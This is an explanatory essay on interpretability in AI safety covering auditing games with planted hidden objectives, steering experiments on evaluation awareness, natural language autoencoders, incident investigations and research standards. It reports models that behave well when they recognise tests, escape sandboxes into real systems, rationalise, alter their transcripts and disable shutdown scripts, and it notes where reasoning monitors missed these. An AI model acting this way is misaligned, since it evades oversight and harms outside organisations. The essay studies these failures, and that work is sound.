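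Five models are too few to prove that the methods were useless, and sandbagging may be harder to detect than an objective that affects ordinary answers. Probes are also only one of many methods of looking inside a model, so the auditors' loss doesn't show whether SAEs or NLAs work. Still, this was the game in which the auditors' position was most realistic.

### Objectives that researchers put there

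Marks and colleagues taught their model an explicit theory of its own behaviour, including a fictional paper to cite, so every method had a clearly defined target. A model that gradually learned to produce what its reward model scores highly during ordinary training might have no such document in its data and no single internal representation of what it was doing.

Planted behaviours can also leave unusual traces. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, enough for simple tools to reveal what some models had learned from synthetic documents. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had the same problem with one of their models, Taboo. Its training had biased its activations towards the secret, which made white-box methods "unrealistically effective".

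Success on an easy model may not show which tool to use on a hard one, because the ranking of the tools changes with the training. This weakens the reply, which can also be made about trojans in image classifiers, that a tool has to find the easy faults first. Activation oracles and SAEs helped to expose the model that opposed AI regulation when it was trained on documents and its secrecy training was mild, but white-box tools on average hindered the audit when the secrecy training was stronger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues do not know which kind of training best resembles that of future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds.

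The artificial setup also makes the tools' task harder in one way, because models trained for secrecy are harder to audit than many naturally flawed models, which are not usually trained to deny their flaws. The hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game also had a real counterpart, since chat models do learn to exploit reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues write that methods from the game informed later audits of Anthropic's production models.

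## Interpretability in safety checks of deployed models

Casper complained in 2023 that engineers hardly used interpretability tools. Anthropic's researchers now use them on commercial models, before release and after something has gone wrong. But people can use a tool regularly without learning much from it, so a better test of its usefulness is whether anyone would have decided differently without it.

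*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the oversight of AI systems into auditing them before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. So far interpretability has had its clearest results in auditing.

### A score of zero

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model has been sharing a company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record.

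According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's abilities and safety tests published with it, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. However, more than 80% of the time Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the test, the score of zero is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

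To find out, the researchers tried to suppress the recognition. They collected 14 directions in activation space that might represent it. Four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, they subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". Another pair contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with one having a conversation.

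The other ten directions were SAE features. Four had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers found the remaining six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested. They then steered the model away from each direction, at every token, as it worked through the scenarios.

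All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, at rates mostly between 0 and 5% and at worst 8–9%. In the scenario about the students, steering away from the "testing" direction led the model to do its routine tasks and then delete the files. Its original answer had not mentioned a test, so reading that answer would not have shown that recognizing the test played a part.

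As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features at the same strength. These reduced talk of testing by less and never caused misbehaviour, which rules out the simplest objection, that any strong intervention makes the model misbehave. The control is less informative about the directions made from prompts, because those directions varied in length and the researchers matched the random features only to the other SAE features.

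The SAE had no obvious advantage over the pairs of sentences, which take a minute each to write. In a separate set of longer, automated audits, the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the contrast between fictional and real scenarios both increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The SAE may still have helped by suggesting a direction that nobody would have thought to write a pair for.

The effect also depended on the test:

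| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misbehaviour, no steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, the highest rate of 8–9% is close to Sonnet 4's 11%, so recognising the test might account for most of the improvement. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40% of the time, so recognition seems to explain little of the improvement there. Both estimates are rough and could be too low, because steering may have removed only part of the recognition. The honeypot estimate could also be too high, because 8–9% is the highest figure from 14 directions, at strengths the researchers had tuned to produce visible effects.

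### Did the steering itself cause the misbehaviour?

A steering vector can change more than the concept it is named after. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations represent recognition of a test and concern about ethics, and their values are 4 and 3. A researcher believes that the direction (0.8, 0.6) represents only the first, and subtracts five units of it. This removes both, since (4, 3) − (4, 3) = (0, 0). The model stops mentioning tests and starts misbehaving. The researcher concludes that recognising the test had made it behave well, but the misbehaviour could also come from the loss of its concern about ethics.

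Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the text that activated the SAE features had much to do with right and wrong. It also considered whether steering had simply impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do discuss it.

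The random features only partly address this, because subtracting a direction that the model relies on in these scenarios could disrupt its reasoning more than subtracting an unrelated one. There is also some evidence that directions unrelated to testing can have a similar effect. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that positive emotions in the model reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions.

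A check without steering weakly supported Anthropic's explanation. The researchers took 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 that occasionally misbehaved. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, but most of the variation had other causes.

The researchers could also detect unspoken recognition without looking at activations. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score. They exaggerated the difference between the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4:

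amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If the old model gives a word a score of 1 and the new model gives it 2, setting α to 1 raises the score to 3. The amplified model called one scenario a test, although Sonnet 4.5 itself had not. This suggests that the recognition was already present in Sonnet 4.5's scores, but too weak to appear in its answer. The steering experiment still added something, because amplification does not show whether recognition affects behaviour.

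Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, judging that it was very likely one of the most trustworthy models to date, partly because even the steered model misbehaved no more often than Sonnet 4. It also called for more realistic tests and for white-box audits to become standard.

The next system card, for Claude Haiku 4.5, shows a clearer change. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from an older set of tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because it no longer trusted them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested and had probably recognised the tests at other times without saying so. The steering experiment made that inference more credible, but the model's remarks alone might have been enough for Anthropic to make the same decision.

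### Turning activations into text

Unlike steering, the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 do not require researchers to choose a direction first. An NLA pairs two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor.

The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation vector. One position in the prompt holds the vector itself, in place of the vector for a word. The verbaliser then writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the model's layers up to the one the vector came from, reads these passages and tries to produce the original vector. The measure of success is

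fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. The researchers therefore first train it on summaries of the text that produced each activation, written by another Claude model. This gives a score of about 0.3–0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions from which the activation can be closely reconstructed. A penalty for drifting too far from its initial style helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs scored 0.6–0.8.

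Their most useful result concerned a fault nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most plausible cue for Russian in the conversation. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and found such examples when they searched the data.

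This is close to what Casper had asked for. As in his parable, the cause was in the training data, but here the model's internals gave the researchers a reason to look for that kind of error. They did not measure how long it would have taken to find the error by reading the odd answers and searching the data.

NLAs also helped explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. Researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features affect an output, and found that the model's earlier answer had outweighed the calculator's. The descriptions mentioned deception only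 when the model reported 491, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16% of cases on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said it was being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

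To get these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had a language model judge the NLA's description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of about one in 290 descriptions would produce the 16%, since 1 − (1 − 1/290)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16. The percentages therefore don't give the probability that the model thinks it is being tested, and the researchers use them only to compare tests or conditions.

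The comparisons are more persuasive. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using Claude to write code, the NLA flagged two, and both were about designing tests. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and rewriting the test prompts to sound more realistic tended to lower it.

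Even so, some of what the NLA detects may be familiarity with a format. One description counted as awareness characterised the text only as "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a type of problem without concluding that it is being tested. The measure can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, and even the descriptions for tokens next to the model's open remarks about testing did not mention testing.

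### The explanation may be invented

Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so an NLA's two parts could develop a private code in which, for instance, the order of the passages carried information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

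A description can be false even when its words have their ordinary meaning. One NLA description of a text about Korean historical records included a reference to a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate hardly changed during training. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred in the descriptions of several tokens was more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description tended to harm reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was not consistent enough to show which individual claims were true.

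The researchers also tested whether editing a description changed the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house".

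In another experiment, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Editing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making certain words more likely.

These experiments show that the descriptions contain information about the activations, but not that a claim about the model's suspicions or motives is correct, because there is no original text to compare it with. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so given an activation that represents a contrived blackmail plot, it might infer that the plot is a test even if the model under study had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this kind of extra inference the most worrying possibility. They think it is less likely than with a model that sees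 the whole conversation, because the verbaliser receives only one vector at a time.

The realism experiment cannot settle whether the verbaliser is guessing, because more realistic prompts would also give a guessing verbaliser less reason to suspect a test. Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations directly, although it can also change what the model writes. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested would be much easier. The researchers prefer NLAs because a model might work out the answer only when asked, or lie. Those arguments are reasonable, but a direct comparison of the two methods would be more convincing.

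In the auditing game, researchers had planted the objective, so they knew the right answer. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no training data won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, so most audits failed even with the tool.

### What the incident investigations used

Anthropic later had to explain misbehaviour that had done real harm. In July 2026, it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of security exercises and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. In August, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first review had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The models' task in the exercises was to break into a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet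 access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

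In a fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to uploading the package. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from using the original route.

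The investigators also examined the model's internals with NLAs and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the lens showed elevated readings for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA gave a stronger hint. The model called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA's description indicated that the environment was real.

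Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, especially for the NLA result. The internet was real and the transcript was full of signs of this, so a description saying that "the network is real" could have reflected those signs even if the model had not concluded that it was. The lens result did have a matched control, though the difference was small.

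The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. When Mythos 5 told questioners that its actions were harmless, the NLA descriptions for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) repeatedly referred to rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only summarise the text.

The researchers asked a second model whether it would stop if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said yes but carried on, and 10 of these showed the rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is useful, but the model did not carry on in only 15 of the 225 answers where it said yes. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signal in them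 even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

Internal evidence therefore supported the new diagnosis but probably did not determine it. The replays and the test with separate copies already show that Mythos 5 read the evidence in a biased way. The investigators say they most trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

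Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Better tools for reading activations would not have made up for the missing test, because they can only show what happens on inputs that somebody has thought to try.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a security benchmark escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability or activations in either OpenAI's 51-page report or the 91-page report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways of faking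 their transcripts, and METR found that they had successfully made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Searching for words is a crude test, but another detail supports Henry's point. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This meant nobody could run new experiments on that model, whatever interpretability might have contributed.

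### Monitoring while the model works

NLAs are too slow for most monitoring, because a monitor has to keep up with the model. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. The Claude runs that led to the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises *Loss of Oversight*, predicts that trust in AI systems will depend increasingly on the quality of oversight as the systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy.

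SAEs and linear probes take far less computation. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used SAE features to search the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. An automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, which revealed cases of manipulation and of bypassing security measures. In one example, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This leaves people fewer transcripts to read, but a percentile threshold always flags some transcripts, even if the model has done nothing wrong.

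Most of the monitors in the incident reports read text. As Henry notes, OpenAI said that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the monitor was not running at the time. Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

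That failure is a good argument for monitoring activations as well. An alarm that went off whenever an NLA described the environment as real while the model called it simulated would have gone off 44 times. But it would have missed the other 190 actions, and nobody knows how often it would go off during harmless work. Anthropic's other safeguards might also make such an alarm unnecessary in cases like this. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

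### How much of the safety case rests on internals

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. One of its eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that appears across most situations. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. White-box results are part of that assessment, at least in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, so they can support only part of the argument. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

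In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

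If they are right, internal evidence has so far done little to show that these models are safe. Their reason for reassurance will also weaken as models improve, so Anthropic would need much better evidence about its models' aims to reach the same conclusion about more capable ones. Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about the whole industry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

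Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Nearly all the white-box evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which built and sells the models. Anthropic has published several results that reflect badly on its products, including the Sonnet 4.5 experiment and the reversal of its July diagnosis. But it chose which experiments to run and what to report, and outsiders cannot repeat them without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained NLAs for open models, so other researchers can test the method but not the findings about Claude. Even the experiment with odd and even numbers does not seem to work through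 Anthropic's public interface, where the model behaves slightly differently.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR independently investigate the four Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and employees. If METR could also run its own experiments on the models' activations, it could check whether the NLA describes an environment as real just as often when the model has good evidence that the environment is simulated.

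## Proposals to judge research by practical tasks

By late 2025, some of the researchers who had built the field's main tools were asking for many of the changes its critics had wanted. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on practical tasks. In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed similar standards for the whole field, and in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change in its priorities.

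### DeepMind's procedure

Smith and colleagues changed course partly because models had started to do things worth explaining, such as recognising when they are being tested and resisting shutdown. Research aimed at complete understanding, including their own, had also progressed less than they had hoped. They spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of SAEs without knowing how much error would be acceptable for any purpose, and learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

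The team's procedure starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) go well. One example is finding hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models, such as an auditing game for hidden goals. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

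They then try the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. They develop something more complicated only if these fail.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's project, which the team supervised, had a clear goal from the beginning. They wanted to stop a model from learning the misleading cues that sometimes appear in training data and can't realistically be removed, such as hints that the model is in training. For their proxy task, they used data in which every example contained such a cue, and they ruled out changing the data. If a tenth of the examples had lacked the cue, they could have given those examples more weight. Several methods failed, including one that removed the unwanted concepts from the gradients. Removing the concepts from the model's activations during training worked. This method could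 prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave more generally.

Other projects begin with curiosity, and the researchers choose a proxy task later. For these, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. Every few days the researchers should ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything interesting. When the time is up, they look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, for another fixed period, and then should drop it.

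The team wants the confirming evidence to make sense to someone who doesn't accept the researchers' interpretation. For example, researchers have weak evidence if they find an SAE feature that affects the output and seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent awareness of being tested. They have stronger evidence if a steering vector made from prompts about testing makes a model blackmail people more often, because anyone can count the blackmail attempts.

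### One project from start to finish

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project on reasoning models went through all these stages. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in working through a problem in writing before it answers, and the base model is the version without that training. The project's larger goal was to understand what models learn from the extra training.

Reasoning models were a promising subject to study because developers increasingly rely on them and many standard interpretability methods fail on them. These models pick each token partly at random, so a researcher cannot follow gradients back through a long chain of reasoning as they could through a single prediction.

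Venhoff and Arcuschin started with a simple measurement. They took text that the reasoning model had written and compared the two models' predictions at each token, using the KL divergence. In its usual form this is

KL = Σ q(t) ln(q(t) / p(t))

where q(t) and p(t) are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to a possible next token t, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only "Wait" and "So" are possible. If the reasoning model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 0.6 ln 12 + 0.4 ln (0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.14. If the models nearly agree, with 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.88 and 0.12, it is about 0.002.

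The two models agreed at most tokens. The large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. When Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at reconsidering too. They therefore guessed that the base model already has this skill, and that the extra training mainly teaches when to use it.

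The team's time limit covers everything up to this point, and the next step is to test the guess. Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally signalled when to backtrack. A steering vector then pushed the base model to do so. Their proxy task, chosen only after they had the idea, was to recover as much of the reasoning model's performance as possible with as little intervention from it as possible. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of that performance.

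This is a good test because it could easily have failed. If the extra training had mostly taught new skills, well-timed reminders would not have helped much. But the result doesn't show how much skill "knowing when" takes. The team points out that a model gets stuck if it reconsiders too rarely and goes in circles if it reconsiders too often, so the reasoning model's timing alone may contribute a lot of skill. A useful comparison would be a base model that reconsiders just as often but at random moments.

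The team did not think it important to compare KL divergence with other ways of finding differences between models. In its view, someone who proposes a method has to show that it beats the alternatives, while someone who proposes an explanation mainly has to make nontrivial predictions that turn out to be correct.

### When reading the model's reasoning is enough

In another investigation, the simplest method solved the problem. A model was working through maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team wanted to know whether this was misalignment or had a harmless explanation.

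Studying the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers read its reasoning first. Gemini seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. With that change, it complied every time, and they ended the investigation without studying its internals.

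The explanation may not hold for other models. The DeepMind team mentions that Palisade found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisting even with the clearer instruction. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine those models' internals, so the team could only speculate that coding models tend to pursue anything that looks like a coding puzzle.

The team no longer thinks that methods for studying internals are inherently more rigorous than reading a model's output. Its scope now includes anything that uses a model's internals, even without explaining them, and anything that explains a model's behaviour, even without using its internals. This is sensible for a team that wants to be useful, but it makes the team's record harder to use as a defence of inner interpretability. The shutdown result, for example, was obtained without methods that look inside a network. Casper's broad view of interpretability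 raised the same difficulty in 2023.

### When the task and the goal come apart

The DeepMind team warns that proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". If 90% of the lies in a benchmark came with such an admission but only 5% of strategic lies did, the detector would do well on the benchmark while missing nearly all the lies that matter.

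The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxy tasks, by asking what the tasks would miss and by testing on different kinds of data. Researchers should change a task if it no longer tracks the North Star. When no good task exists yet, the team would usually rather wait. For example, future models might reason in vectors instead of words, and detecting deception in them would be extremely important, but nobody knows enough about what such models will look like to study this productively.

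Researchers also need to choose carefully which measure to optimise. In the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers could legitimately adjust the steering until the model stopped recognising tests, but adjusting it until the model misbehaved more would have made the rate of misbehaviour meaningless.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Amer, 2026) supports the approach but points out that the team tells researchers to attack their proxies without explaining who should do this, when, or how they would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. The team's history suggests a partial answer. Reconstruction error was in effect a proxy for how useful SAEs were, and the team found out how little it revealed by trying the SAEs on a different task. Researchers could therefore keep a second task that they don't optimise for. If scores on the first task rise while those on the second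 stay flat, something is probably wrong. This works only if the two tasks have different weaknesses, and it would not catch a problem that appears only in future models.

The time limit can also cut off useful projects. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a similar way but explores more freely, and Lindsey finds objective tasks more useful at the end of a project than during it. In one project that his team supervised, Christina Lu and others started with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is. After a month or two, they found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They only then arrived at a practical task, testing whether holding the model to this direction made it harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, might have ended the project too soon.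 The DeepMind team accepts that people with good judgment and early access to new models can relax the rule, but doubts that most of its readers fit that description.

### Research that leads to a decision

Orgad and colleagues address the whole field, including people who want better medical software or fairer loan decisions. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that somebody would not have made without the insight.

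They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, ranging from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. The early work that described MLP blocks as memories rates low on both because it recommended no specific action. Papers that propose a precise change to how people train or deploy models but do not test it rate high only on concreteness. ROME and the chess concepts that human players learned from a machine rate high on both.

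ROME grew out of the work on memories, which is a good argument for tolerating exploratory research. But it also shows a weakness in the second scale. Testing whether an action is useful may show very little about whether the explanation behind it is correct. ROME's edits work almost as well in layers where causal tracing did not find the fact.

The requirement that an insight "inform or guide" an action is also loose. Orgad and colleagues count latent adversarial training as an example because it builds on knowledge of how models represent concepts. Casper had recommended the same technique in 2023, partly because it doesn't require understanding a model's mechanisms.

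### Why researchers do not do this already

Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. A researcher can publish a new interpretability method without showing that it is useful. If the researcher does the extra work of applying it, reviewers may dismiss the result as mere engineering. Most machine learning researchers have to show that a new method improves on the best score on an accepted benchmark, a check that interpretability researchers don't face.

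Other obstacles follow from this. Researchers study small models and single-token predictions because nobody requires them to do more. Engineers rarely adopt the methods because they require specialised knowledge and usually access to a model's weights. Few engineers therefore tell researchers what works, so researchers have little reason to change.

As evidence, Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. The figure could well be higher for the field as a whole, since people presumably sent their more practical work to a workshop with this name. But the reviewers were looking for this fault, and a single objection was enough for a paper to be counted. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently,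 complaints in about 8% of reviews would produce this figure (1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22). The lack of complaints about the other papers also does not show that anyone could act on them.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* also cites a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues of how other researchers use interpretability papers. The study found that people cite these papers mostly for their ideas, and that most citations do not credit a paper with changing how somebody trained, designed or evaluated a model. Mosbach also co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, so the study is not outside confirmation of that paper's argument.

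Citations are an imperfect record of influence, because companies do not publish everything they do and an engineer may use a paper's idea without citing it. Ideas can also take time to become useful. Orgad and colleagues say that research on the circuit that continues repeated sequences directly influenced Mamba, a language model design that is an alternative to the transformer. Still, the study is consistent with the criticism that the field had produced more ideas than tools, and it covers many more papers than the four that Casper examined in 2023.

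### The six-point checklist

Orgad and colleagues propose criteria that depend on who will act. If developers want to change a model, the method should beat prompting and fine-tuning. The explanation should identify the parts that cause the behaviour, hold up in other models and settings, and allow changes that leave unrelated abilities alone. If a doctor is deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, researchers should measure whether the explanation improves the doctor's decisions. Earlier studies suggest that explanations do not reliably help. For regulators, a method is useful if it makes oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as halting a system's deployment.

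They condense this into a six-point checklist. Its requirements can be illustrated with the fault that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language.

| Step | What researchers should do | The fault in Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Name a specific problem | Explain why the model switches language |
| 2. Audience | Decide who could use the findings | People who prepare the training data |
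| 3. Action | State what the findings allow someone to do | Search for translated questions with untranslated answers |
| 4. Validation | Carry out the action and show its effects | The search found such examples |
| 5. Setting | Use large models and natural data | A commercial model before its release |
| 6. Success | Beat standard methods, generalise, avoid side effects and help the audience | No measurement of how fast someone could have found the fault from the answers alone |

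The case does well on every row but the last. A full answer to the fourth point would also include removing the faulty examples and showing that the model stops switching language. The checklist is most useful for exposing such gaps. It sets no standard for how much of a shortfall is acceptable, and very few of the field's best-known results would pass all six points.

Orgad and colleagues admit that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort. They think it is too early to give up, partly because the models being studied have existed in their current form for only about five years.

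### Anthropic's shorter horizon

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to projects that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science, including research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

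One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more, and developers will need monitors that read activations.

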